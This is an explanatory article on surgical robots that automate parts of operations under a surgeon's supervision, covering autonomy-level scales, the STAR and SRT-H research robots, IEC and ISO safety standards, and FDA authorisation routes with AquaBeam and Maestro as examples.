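# Surgical robots that automate parts of an operation under a surgeon's supervision: definitions, standards, evidence and liability

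## What supervised autonomy in surgery means

In supervised autonomy, a surgical robot carries out part of an operation on its own. A surgeon approves what it is to do, watches it and can take over. A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves an instrument in a patient's body. The best-known ones move only as a surgeon directs. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms reproduce the movement at the operating table. Robots with supervised autonomy are in clinical use to mill out bone for an artificial hip and to cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water. In laboratories, they have sewn bowel and worked on gallbladders.

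A surgical robot works under supervised autonomy whether it waits for a surgeon's consent before each stitch or sews a whole row after a single approval. Researchers have drawn up scales that define levels of autonomy by how much of the deciding and acting the robot does. These scales do not match each other, and people apply the same scale differently.

### From teleoperation to a robot that acts

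In teleoperation, the surgeon controls every movement of the robot from a console. The standard example is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed systems and over 10 million operations performed with them. Software in a teleoperated robot can scale down the surgeon's hand movements at the instrument tip or filter out tremor, but the surgeon still starts and steers each movement.

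When the robot performs a step itself, the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, use this change to distinguish autonomy from assistance. The surgeon makes a few separate decisions, such as where to start, whether to accept a plan and when to stop, and the robot moves the instrument between them. They expected specialists' work to shift towards diagnosis and decision-making, and warned that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline. Such a decline would be a problem because takeover, the surgeon's resumption of control during an automated task, may mean finishing the job by hand. Supervision also carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a surgeon who has seen the robot place twenty good stitches may accept a bad one.

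### The parts of an operation

How much a robot does alone depends on how large a part of the operation it takes on. *COMPASS* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2022) divides an operation into procedures, procedures into steps, steps into tasks, tasks into gestures, and gestures into motion primitives. In an operation to remove a diseased piece of bowel, rejoining the two cut ends is a step. Surgeons call any such joining of two tubes an anastomosis. Running a row of stitches along one side of the join is a task, pushing the needle through the tissue is a gesture, and closing the gripper on the needle is a motion primitive.

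Hutchinson and colleagues need only six primitives for the practice tasks they studied: touch, untouch, grasp, release, push and pull. They model a task as a finite state machine, a diagram of possible situations and the primitives that lead from one to the next. Each situation specifies which gripper holds or touches what, and whether the needle is clear of the material, touching it or in it. In principle, each primitive can also include constraints, such as zones that the tool must not enter.

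Even a short row of stitches is repetitive. After removing the prostate, the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra with an average of 24 stitches, according to *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*. The paper divides each stitch into handling the needle, driving it and withdrawing it.

Researchers use "subtask" in different ways. Hutchinson and colleagues use it to mean a gesture. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* (Mlambo, Shields and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Intuitive Surgical and several hospitals, places subtasks one level above gestures. One of its subtasks is freeing a bend of the colon from its attachments by a particular route, which is far more work than one push of a needle. A claim to have automated "a surgical subtask" may therefore refer to a single gesture or to a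 larger step like this one.

Most current work aims to automate tasks and subtasks, however those terms are defined. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect near-term progress in keyhole surgery on soft organs to come from robots that carry out surgeon-approved subtasks under safety constraints, starting with jobs such as holding the camera steady. In blood-vessel surgery, they see little need to automate a whole procedure and would begin with the hardest parts, leaving the easy ones to local staff. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim higher and claim "step-level autonomy" for a robot working on gallbladders. Gallbladder removal also involves dissection (separating one tissue from another), which surgeons often do by electrosurgery, using electric current to cut tissue or seal vessels.

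### One row of stitches under two kinds of supervision

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews bowel. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with two arms, one carrying a motorised suturing tool and the other a camera system that measures the tissue in three dimensions. People prepare the bowel for suturing. In the team's operations on pigs, a surgeon found and cut a loop of bowel and hung the two open ends side by side on temporary threads, and the team fixed fluorescent markers to the corners so that the camera could find them.

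In the live pigs, the software calculated where the stitches should go, and the operator approved the plan and fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch. For each stitch, the robot moved its tool to the planned point and fired the needle only after the operator approved.

On artificial bowel the same team let the operator approve a whole plan. The sequence ran like this:

1. The operator starts planning from a screen. The software waits for the tissue to come to rest between breaths, scans it, and works out two sets of stitch positions.
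2. The software filters both plans for noise and predicts whether the tool would collide with the bowel. It discards unusable plans and calculates new ones.
3. The operator picks a plan, either evenly spaced stitches or the same with extra ones at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits while a human assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
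5. The camera scans the bowel again. If a marker has moved more than 3 mm, a message prompts the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise the robot goes on with the old one.

The limit is 3 mm because a larger shift exceeds half the width of the tool's jaw, and a stitch placed according to the old plan would land in the wrong spot.

| | Teleoperation | Approval of every stitch | Approval of the whole plan |
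|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the stitches | Surgeon | Software | Software, in two versions |
| Approves | No separate approval | Operator: the plan, then each firing of the needle | Operator: the plan, and any new plan after the tissue shifts |
| Acts | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot |
| Watches | Surgeon | Operator, with software tracking the tissue | Operator, with software tracking the tissue |
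| Stops and corrects | Surgeon | Operator | Operator |

STAR's software could detect that the bowel had moved, but it had no sensor to tell whether both layers of bowel were in the jaw before the needle fired, so a person had to notice when a stitch missed. The operator then interrupted the plan, shifted the tool slightly from the screen, repeated the stitch and restarted the automatic mode. This was a mild form of takeover, because nobody had to suture by hand. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) sets a broader requirement for a proposed robotic assistant, that the surgeon have an emergency stop and immediate override available at all times.

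Moving from the second column to the third removes the need for the operator to approve each irreversible act. Under stitch-by-stitch approval, the needle does not move if the operator does nothing, but without that approval step the operator must notice a problem in time to stop the robot.

### Two scales, level by level

Yang and colleagues proposed their six levels in 2017 to start a discussion, noting that medical robots lacked the kind of agreed automation levels that road vehicles had. Lee, Baker and colleagues adapted the idea in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024) to classify devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), runs from 0 to 5, but level 0 means there is no robot, so robots can receive only five grades. Both scales depend on who performs the four functions used to describe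 a degree of autonomy in an international technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (LASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. Teleoperation and motion scaling belong here. | No robotic equipment. |
| 1 | Robot assistance. The human has continuous control and the robot gives mechanical guidance, for example by software barriers that restrict the tool. | Robot assistance. The surgeon controls every movement. The robot gives passive support (teleoperation, tremor filtering) or active guidance (force feedback, limits on motion). |
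| 2 | Task autonomy. The robot performs a specific task that a human starts, and the human monitors and intervenes as needed. | Task autonomy. The robot runs preprogrammed actions for a task. The surgeon supplies the information that defines them. |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy. The robot generates strategies. The human selects one or approves the robot's own selection. | Conditional autonomy. The robot proposes strategies from the patient's own data. The surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot executes and monitors it. |
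| 4 | High autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a trainee surgeon. | High-level autonomy. The robot selects the best plan and executes it after the surgeon approves. It can finish without help, though it may request some. |
| 5 | Full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation with no human. | Full autonomy. The robot plans and performs the whole procedure without prior approval. |

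The row of stitches illustrates the boundaries between levels. If the surgeon indicates where the row should go and the robot sews it, the robot is at level 2; Yang and colleagues use almost exactly this example. If the software works out two plans and the operator picks one, the robot has reached level 3 on either scale, at least for planning. If the software picks the better plan itself and the operator only has to approve it, the robot is still at level 3 under Yang and colleagues' wording, but at level 4 under Lee and colleagues', provided that it could also complete the job unaided.

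Yang and colleagues also say that a level 3 surgical robot can do its task without close oversight. STAR meets the planning part of their description but arguably not the oversight part, because its operator checked for missed stitches throughout.

### Same robot, different number

Saeidi and colleagues call da Vinci the best-known example of level 0. Under LASR it is level 1, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* discusses it at that level. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, also place remote manipulation at level 1, on a six-level scale. The writers agree about what da Vinci does but start counting levels in different places.

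Papers disagree more fundamentally about how to classify robots that cut bone. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, a robot that prepares hip and knee bones for implants, at level 3 because its software designs a plan for the individual patient and the surgeon supervises the cutting. Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot acts on the tissue while the surgeon watches. Yet in their own account the surgeon validates the plan and the robot then runs a programmed sequence, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of level 4, in which the robot makes medical decisions. In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places robots that drill the jaw under supervision at level 2 on the 2017 scale.

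Ratings can also be inconsistent within a single paper. In *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) rate milestones using levels that they attribute to the 2017 scale. The da Vinci system is at level 0, but a tongue-base operation with the same system is at level 2. They rate ROBODOC, an early robot that prepared the thigh bone for hip replacement, at level 0 for its work in 1992 and level 2 for knee replacement in 2000, and its successor, the TSolution, at level 3. They also rate the 2016 version of STAR at level 3, but Saeidi and colleagues, several of whom built it, rate it at level 2.

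The term "supervised autonomy" is itself used inconsistently. Nagy and Haidegger use it for level 3 alone, but in the ordinary sense a level 2 robot watched by a surgeon is also supervised. Such confusion leads to errors about which devices exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* gives suturing as an example of what level 3 devices cleared in the United States can do, but Lee and colleagues found three such devices, none of which sutures. The devices mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

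### Why a level does not measure risk

Lee and colleagues place the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles, at level 3 and the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, at level 2. The ARTAS iX ranks higher because its software does more of the planning, though harvesting hair is probably the less dangerous procedure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues similarly wrote in 2017 that medical robots, unlike self-driving cars, face a nearly limitless range of tasks, environments and risks.

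Nagy and Haidegger separately score the robot's independence from humans, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the surroundings. A robot that moves blocks between pegs on a training board without help would score high on independence, though it could not injure a patient. Stopping sudden bleeding is at the top of their scale of task complexity, and mistakes would be dangerous at any level of autonomy.

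The level of autonomy is relevant to danger. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of a harmful malfunction to grow as human oversight decreases and the machine perceives and decides more. That is plausible if everything else stays the same, but different operations also differ in other ways that can affect the risk.

A level of autonomy also doesn't specify the operating domain, which is the stated conditions of task, anatomy, equipment and patient under which an automated function is meant to work. STAR's domain is narrow because the bowel has to hang where the camera can see it and the tool can reach it, and in these experiments it also had to carry markers. The robot's level gives no assurance that it will work outside those conditions.

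### Engineered systems and learned policies

STAR is mostly an engineered system that follows steps its programmers wrote: measure the surface, space the stitches 3 mm apart, check for collisions, move to the first point, and measure again. An engineer can inspect each of these rules, and the surgeon can look at the planned stitches before any needle moves. Some components are learned, such as the neural network that recognises pauses in breathing, which the team trained on 9,294 labelled examples of tissue motion.

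A learned system replaces much of the explicit plan with a policy, a trained program that turns camera images and robot positions into the robot's next movements. Developers usually train the policy to copy recorded human demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. Kim and colleagues' SRT-H has two policies. The upper one chooses the next task and expresses it as an instruction in words, and the lower one turns that instruction into movement. When the lower policy makes a mistake, the upper one can issue a corrective instruction.

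Axel Krieger, who worked on both robots, compared the older one to a robot taught to drive along a mapped route, according to Medical Device Developments' *Autonomous surgical robot reaches new milestone in gallbladder procedures*. In this comparison, the learned system is meant to cope with unmapped roads. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes the same trade-off between model-based methods, which put predictability and safety first, and learned methods, which adapt and scale better.

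STAR's operator approves a set of points in space, but a policy that produces its movements as it goes may have no complete path to approve beforehand. The surgeon then has to judge the robot by its current instruction and what it is visibly doing. Some developers try to keep a learned policy's output checkable. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes a learned policy for cutting knee bone that outputs verifiable motion primitives. It also shows that learned control is not confined to soft tissue, though most of the prominent examples are there.

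### Why soft tissue is harder than bone

Because bone keeps its shape, a surgeon can plan the cuts on a scan taken before the operation, align the scan with the patient on the table, and have the robot follow the plan while a tracker corrects for movement of the whole bone. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* reports that most work on autonomy is in structured fields such as orthopaedics and laser eye surgery, and this predictability is a large part of the reason. The robots need little ability to interpret what they are cutting. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues note that the TSolution One cannot distinguish types of tissue and simply carries out its scheduled cuts.

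Bowel moves with each breath and changes shape when a tool pulls on it, so a robot cannot rely on a plan made from last week's scan. It also differs from one patient to the next. In the pig operations, the tissue lay still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath and the needle took half a second to pass through, so the robot had to time the needle's arrival to fit that pause. Blood can hide the landmarks that the camera follows, which is one reason the STAR team used fluorescent markers that remain visible through it. Cutting also changes the anatomy by creating surfaces that did not exist when the software made its plan.

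STAR's software also cannot work out how hard the tool is pressing on the bowel. The force sensor sits at the end of the robot arm, outside the body, and picks up the push of the abdominal wall along with the pull of the thread. Saeidi and colleagues count at least seven unknown forces and torques but only six measurements, too few to separate one force from another.

Experimenters add these difficulties in stages. Phantom tests use an artificial model of tissue. The STAR team mounted theirs on a platform that moved 3 mm back and forth 14 times a minute to imitate breathing, and retightened the supporting threads partway through to deform it. Ex vivo tests use real tissue outside a living body, which has natural texture and variation but does not bleed because it has no circulation. In vivo tests take place in a living animal or person. In its in vivo tests, the STAR team encountered swollen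 bowel that did not fit in the tool's jaw, gas leaking from the inflated abdomen, and a tool that bent under the pressure of the port through which it entered. When Nagy and Haidegger surveyed research on automating surgical subtasks in 2022, most of it had not reached in vivo tests. Researchers usually tested on simplified silicone phantoms, and the training exercise they automated most often was peg transfer, which involves no tissue.

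## Technical safety standards for surgical robots

A technical standard sets out requirements that experts have agreed on for a type of product, along with ways to check them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write the main standards for surgical robots. In their documents, "shall" marks a requirement that a manufacturer has to meet to claim compliance, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks one permissible way to comply. The IEC publishes its standards as recommendations and does not certify products itself. Independent bodies check products against the standards. A standard gains legal force only where a government adopts it or a regulator relies on it when authorising devices.

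The general standard, IEC 60601-1, applies to all medical electrical equipment, from operating tables to ultrasound machines. Each particular standard adds to, replaces or deletes parts of it for one type of equipment, and takes priority where the two differ. The particular standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, *Medical electrical equipment* (2019).

| Document | Subject | What the manufacturer has to do |
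|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Medical electrical equipment in general | Protect people from electric shock, moving parts, heat and similar dangers |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Control the risks from faulty motion, from degraded information and from use alongside other equipment |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep checking after sale |
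| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | Find out how users could misread or mishandle the device, and test the design with them |
| IEC 62304 | Software | Develop and maintain software by a controlled process, stricter where a failure could do more harm |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Degree of autonomy | Nothing mandatory (it gives guidance) |

### What IEC 80601-2-77 requires

IEC 80601-2-77 covers "robotically assisted surgical equipment", which is medical equipment with a programmable, powered mechanism that helps to place or manipulate an instrument inside the body. The working group avoided the word "robot" because regulators had objected that it implied the machine, rather than the surgeon, was performing the operation. The definition does not depend on how the software controls the mechanism, so a robot that sutures with a learned policy would fall under it just as da Vinci does. *Safety of Surgical Robots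 and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) lists da Vinci, ROBODOC and the hair-harvesting ARTAS as within the scope. Chinzei led the project and based the paper on a draft of the standard shortly before its publication.

The standard centers on two items of essential performance, meaning performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must ensure that no unacceptable risk arises if either the information essential to the surgery or the control of the instrument's motion degrades. Chinzei draws these as a loop, with information passing from the patient through the robot to the surgeon and movement passing back the other way.

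That description fits teleoperation well, but when the robot acts by itself, its software also uses the information. If the planning software and the surgeon both depend on one camera, blood on the lens can cause the robot to misplace a stitch and also prevent the surgeon from seeing the mistake. A manufacturer that analysed the two effects separately could overestimate the protection that the surgeon provides.

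The IEC standard defines a protective stop as an interruption that halts motion to control a risk but leaves the robot able to resume. A person or the software can trigger it. It can also cut the energy to an instrument, which matters in electrosurgery. The standard's annexes cover the different stopping functions and how to calculate stopping performance and minimum distances.

Under the general standard, an operator who continuously monitors a movement and can react to it counts as protection against someone being trapped in the machinery. A surgeon watching the view from inside the abdomen cannot see the robot's arms moving outside it, so, according to Chinzei, the surgical robot standard lets an assistant surgeon or nurse monitor them.

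Equipment used alongside the robot creates further risks. *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1*, a summary of the standard by the Japanese medical device regulator PMDA, lists the thermal, electrical and mechanical risks of combined use as one of the standard's two main additions to IEC 60601-1. For example, electrosurgical current can leak into other instruments and disturb the robot's control system. In automated dissection, the robot would be moving the instrument that causes this disturbance.

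Chinzei lists what the working group left out: methods for testing accuracy and repeatability, and requirements for image guidance and for robots with some autonomy. Chinzei explains that the group left out autonomy because more experience was needed before anyone wrote mandatory rules. The amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023), did not address autonomy either. It updated references to other standards and revised the text on indicator lights, such as yellow for cutting and blue for coagulation, without changing which colours a manufacturer may use.

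### The 2026 draft

ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* describes a 52-page draft of a second edition that will replace the 2019 edition. Voting on the draft closed on 29 August 2026, according to the project record for IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*.

Standards bodies sell the full text of the draft, and little more than its statement of scope is public. That statement, in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), excludes equipment for radiotherapy, nuclear medicine and radiation dosimetry, and says that other medical equipment can work with a surgical robot for planning and visualisation during an operation. It does not mention automated functions, and the public text does not show whether the rest of the draft adds requirements for them.

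The companion draft for rehabilitation robots, also titled *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2026), defines such a robot as having a level of autonomy greater than zero and excludes devices with none, whereas the surgical draft's scope covers robots with and without autonomy. This difference is weak evidence about the surgical draft's other clauses, since a standard can regulate a function that its scope does not name.

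### How the autonomy guidance works

IEC TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), is a technical report, which informs manufacturers without binding them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. Nagy and Haidegger quote a definition of degree of autonomy as a taxonomy based on the equipment's properties and capabilities related to autonomy.

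The manufacturer determines the degree of autonomy by examining four functions that the surgical scales also draw on: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. The report offers three classification methods, descriptive, binary and weighted. The weighted method treats each function separately. Chinzei notes that results from one method cannot be converted to another, so a degree means little unless the manufacturer also names the method. The IEC discourages using "automatic" to describe a degree of autonomy and reserves "autonomous" for full autonomy.

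The report then takes the manufacturer through the analysis, roughly in this order:

1. Define the intended use, and identify the characteristics of the device and the patient that affect safety.
2. Choose controls for each risk according to a hierarchy. In ISO 14971, a safer design comes first, then protective measures such as interlocks, and warnings and training last.
3. Consider the operator: what that person knows about the situation, how fast they can react, what they can see, hear and feel, and whether they can detect a malfunction.
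4. Apply the software standard, and manage the risks of any network to which the device connects.
5. Reconsider basic safety and essential performance in light of the degree of autonomy.

The report does not derive a risk level from the degree of autonomy. Chinzei explains that autonomy introduces no new hazard but can introduce new sources of hazardous situations. ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard, such as a needle, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to that hazard. The needle is a hazard whether a surgeon or a robot drives it, but automating it creates a new source of exposure if the surgeon loses track of what the robot is about to do. The IEC warns of this problem with an example from aviation, where manufacturers often added automation to reduce risk and investigators found that it was a major contributor to some fatal accidents.

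IEC states that the report is not a basis for a test procedure, and that higher autonomy was still too new for general standardisation in 2017. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* describes the replacement now in preparation, a technical specification that will use the term "level of autonomy" and also cover medical software. The proposal for it, IEC's *PNW TS 62A-1712 ED1*, gives a mainly administrative reason for the change, which is that IEC has to turn its technical reports into technical specifications. The new document will still offer guidance.

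### The standards applied to one automated stitch

The 2017 report works through six examples, including a bone-shaping robot and an automated defibrillator, but none of them involves suturing. For a robot that sews bowel after a surgeon approves the plan, as STAR does, a manufacturer's analysis might include these rows:

| What goes wrong | Essential performance affected | Control | Test of the control |
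|---|---|---|---|
| The needle enters at the wrong site because the bowel has moved or the camera has misread it | Information, then motion | The robot rescans before each stitch and will not fire if the tissue has moved beyond a limit | Shift a phantom by distances just under and just over the limit, cover landmarks with blood, and count the stitches that the robot should have withheld |
| The tool presses too hard | Motion | A force sensor near the tip triggers a protective stop | Press the tool against a calibrated sensor while the entry port pushes it sideways, and record the peak force |
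| The thread tears the tissue as it tightens | Motion and information | The robot limits thread tension and checks the image for tearing | Tighten stitches ex vivo in sound, swollen and fragile bowel, and record the tension at which each tears |
| The surgeon takes over too late | Information | The screen shows the next movement, and the robot pauses by itself when its measurements are doubtful | Introduce faults without warning in a simulated operation, and time how long surgeons take to stop the robot safely |

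Timing determines which of these controls can work. After a fault, the tool travels about *d* = *v*(*t*ₕ + *t*ₘ), where *v* is its speed, *t*ₕ the time the surgeon needs to notice and react, and *t*ₘ the time the machine needs to stop. At 10 mm per second, with one second for the surgeon and a tenth of a second for the machine, the tool moves 11 mm, more than three times the 3 mm spacing between STAR's stitches. STAR's needle passes through the bowel in half a second, so a surgeon who needs that long to react cannot prevent a misplaced stitch once the needle has started. Any control against stitching at the wrong site therefore has to act before the needle fires. The surgeon's stop button is still useful against slower failures, such as a thread gradually pulling too tight.

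Stopping a surgical robot can itself harm the patient. If the robot freezes with a needle halfway through the bowel, the tissue keeps moving with each breath and pulls against the needle. The manufacturer therefore has to design both how the robot stops and what it does while stopped. For example, the robot might slacken the thread while holding the needle still. Someone also has to be able to free the tissue if the robot cannot resume.

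The force row shows a weakness in STAR's design. Its sensor also picks up the push of the abdominal wall, so a force limit based on it could stop the robot unnecessarily, or fail to stop it when the bowel is under strain. If false stops are frequent, a surgeon who is used to dismissing them may also dismiss a necessary one.

How many times to run each test is a separate decision. If a robot places 300 test stitches without misplacing any, the true rate of misplaced stitches is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If each stitch had an independent 1% chance of being misplaced, a join with 24 stitches would still have at least one misplaced stitch about 21% of the time. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply the numbers.

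### Should there be pass marks?

The standards do not set a maximum error in stitch spacing, a minimum pressure that a sewn bowel must withstand without leaking, or a minimum distance between an automated cut and a structure the surgeon wants to preserve. Two manufacturers could follow the same process, choose different limits and both comply. A hospital comparing their robots would have no common measurement, because IEC 80601-2-77 does not specify a shared method for testing accuracy.

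In *The robotic PIANO*, a review of control and teamwork in robotic surgery, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) argue that manufacturers should supply a declaration with every automated function. It would state the function's operating domain and the conditions it needs, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands control back, who may override it and who answers for supervising it. For STAR's stitch, the operating domain might be hanging, marked bowel with no active bleeding. The uncertainty would be the likely error in the needle's entry point, in millimetres, and the handover plan would specify who takes the needle and in what state the robot leaves it.

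Marano and colleagues show why the conditions matter with the example of teleoperated suturing. While the field is calm, the console surgeon controls the camera and the needle, and the bedside assistant keeps agreed jobs such as suction and emergency access to the patient. When brisk bleeding hides the field, this arrangement gets in the way if the surgeon keeps functions that someone at the bedside should take over. Automated suturing would need the same plan for reassigning functions, and the software would also have to detect that it had left its operating domain. The review also cites a program for analysing instrument movements that was 97.1% accurate on new people but only 61% to 95% accurate on other tasks.

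The declaration is one recommendation within a wider framework that the team derived from a narrative review. The team says that nobody has yet validated the framework or tested whether different observers would apply it consistently. The proposal also sets no thresholds, so a manufacturer could satisfy the list by declaring a large uncertainty or an operating domain so narrow that few patients fit it. The declaration would at least let a surgeon see the limits before approving the plan.

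There are good reasons not to set fixed pass marks yet. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robots that mill bone, harvest hair and operate inside the abdomen, so a single accuracy figure would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Even within bowel surgery, the best stitch spacing may vary along the join, and a rule favouring even spacing would count against STAR's plan with extra stitches at the corners. Developers might also tune their robots to the test. A join that holds water in a bench test might still not heal in a patient, and the test does not measure blood supply.

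Standards also change slowly. The working group for IEC 80601-2-77 formed in 2015, and the standard appeared in 2019 with advice that countries wait at least three years before adopting it. A poorly chosen number in a standard could therefore stay in force long after surgeons had found a better one.

Most of these objections apply to a universal threshold and are much weaker against a common test method. Manufacturers could all measure spacing error and leak pressure in the same way, on specified tissue, and publish the results with the robot's declared operating domain. Surgeons could then compare robots without a committee first deciding how good a stitch must be. A committee could set a minimum for a particular operation once clinical data showed which measurements predict leaks or injuries in patients.

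## How regulators authorise automated surgical functions

The technical standards do not set pass marks, so regulators have to decide how much evidence a robot needs before hospitals can buy it. The United States, the European Union and China all do this under their general rules for medical devices, which classify devices mainly by intended use and risk and have no separate route for automated surgery.

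### The three American routes

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Every manufacturer has to meet general controls, such as registering the device and reporting injuries. Makers of Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which the agency writes for a specific type of device.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer has to show |
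|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, often from bench tests alone |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | That general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| PMA | The device is high-risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from the device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials |

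In a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as an existing device, called the predicate. Its technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the law does not require them in every case. A device authorised through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later devices, but one approved through a PMA cannot.

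A company that wanted to sell a robot that sews bowel by itself could name da Vinci as the predicate. It could argue that the intended use is the same because both machines drive a needle through tissue. The FDA would then have to decide whether letting software control the needle raises a new kind of safety question. It seems to, because the surgeon would have to notice the software's mistakes in time to stop them, a task that does not arise when the surgeon steers the needle.

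### What the FDA has authorised

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records to find the surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 and graded each on their LASR scale.

| LASR level | Robots | Robots with clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assistance) | 42 (86%) | 13 (31%) |
| 2 (task autonomy) | 4 (8%) | 3 (75%) |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | 3 (6%) | 3 (100%) |
| All | 49 | 19 (39%) |

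The FDA authorised 44 of the 49 robots (90%) through the 510(k) route and the other five through De Novo. Among the seven robots at levels 2 and 3, only AquaBeam came through De Novo.

The overall figure of 39% understates the evidence for automation, because most of the robots without clinical data were at level 1. Six of the seven robots above level 1 had clinical data. The count does not cover the size of those studies or whether they tested the automated function itself. It also cannot show how often robots take the PMA route, because the team searched the 510(k) and De Novo databases and a registry of device identifiers, but not the PMA database.

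Few of the robots used machine learning. Two did according to their FDA documents, and the makers of three others advertised it on their websites, although the FDA summaries for those three did not mention it.

The FDA's terminology lags behind these machines. The agency prefers "robotically-assisted surgical device", and its page for patients and doctors, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, explains that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. That description fits da Vinci but not the TSolution One, whose motorised arm prepares the bone according to a plan that the surgeon makes from a CT scan (*TSolution One Total Knee Application*, from Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA files). The FDA (2019) cleared the knee version as a "stereotaxic instrument", a category for devices that guide tools to a position in the body.

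Strictly speaking, the agency has not contradicted itself, because its page treats robotically-assisted devices as one of several types of computer-assisted system. But at least one robot on the American market does cut tissue on its own, and a patient who read the page could reasonably conclude that none does.

### AquaBeam and its special controls

AquaBeam uses a waterjet to remove prostate tissue that blocks the flow of urine. The surgeon watches live ultrasound, marks landmarks, and sets the angles and depth of the cut. Software turns these choices into a treatment profile. When the surgeon presses a foot pedal, motors move the waterjet through the planned volume.

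No device similar to the AquaBeam System was on the market, so its manufacturer, Procept BioRobotics, filed a De Novo request in April 2017. The FDA granted it that December. *AQUABEAM System*, Innolitics' copy of the agency's summary, reports that the evidence included bench tests, such as cutting potatoes, and operations on eight beagles. It also included a randomised trial in 181 men, which found the device no worse than the standard operation.

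The De Novo order also created a new device type with its own special controls. eCFR's *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal*, the online text of the regulation, requires the manufacturer of any such device to provide:

- clinical testing that records all adverse events and measures the improvement in urinary symptoms
- training for physicians, including how to override or stop the cutting
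- animal tests showing that the jet removes the intended tissue in a controlled way without injuring what lies next to it
- bench tests of how accurately and repeatably the jet hits its target, and of its effect on target and non-target tissue
- software verification, validation and hazard analysis
- labelling that summarises the clinical results, including adverse events

The remaining controls cover electrical safety, sterility, shelf life and similar matters.

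These controls address automation mostly through the training requirement. The manufacturer must teach surgeons how to stop the jet, but the regulation does not require it to measure whether they stop it in time. The regulation also sets no maximum targeting error. The manufacturer's own programme goes beyond the regulation's requirements, with a simulator, practice on cadavers or similar models, and an experienced proctor at the first cases until the surgeon is proficient.

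The regulation also defines the device type without referring to autonomy. It describes a fluid jet system as a device that cuts prostate tissue with pressurised fluid and can either image the area or work with a separate imaging device. A later device with more automated planning could fit the same definition, so its manufacturer could file a 510(k). The FDA cleared Procept's next robot, HYDROS, by that route in August 2024 (FDA, 2024). The special controls still apply to each later device, so its manufacturer must supply clinical testing, but the regulation does not require a randomised trial.

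### Maestro and its moving camera

Moon Surgical's Maestro stands at the operating table and holds instruments for keyhole surgery with two motorised arms. The surgeon moves an instrument by its ordinary handle, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go.

An optional feature, ScoPilot, moves the camera automatically. Software finds the surgical tools in the video image. When the surgeon turns the feature on and chooses a tool, the arm moves the camera to follow its tip, so the surgeon does not have to put an instrument down or ask an assistant to adjust the view. The software recognises tool tips with a machine-learning model that the manufacturer locked before sale, so the model does not learn during operations.

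The FDA (2025) cleared ScoPilot by 510(k) in March 2025. Its predicates were the earlier Maestro, which had no automatic camera, and Autolap, an older camera holder that used conventional computer vision to follow a chosen tool. Moon Surgical tested the tool recognition on separate videos, including videos of instrument brands absent from the training data. It also measured delay and positioning accuracy, tested the emergency stop, and ran human factors and cadaver tests. The public summary lists no trial in patients.

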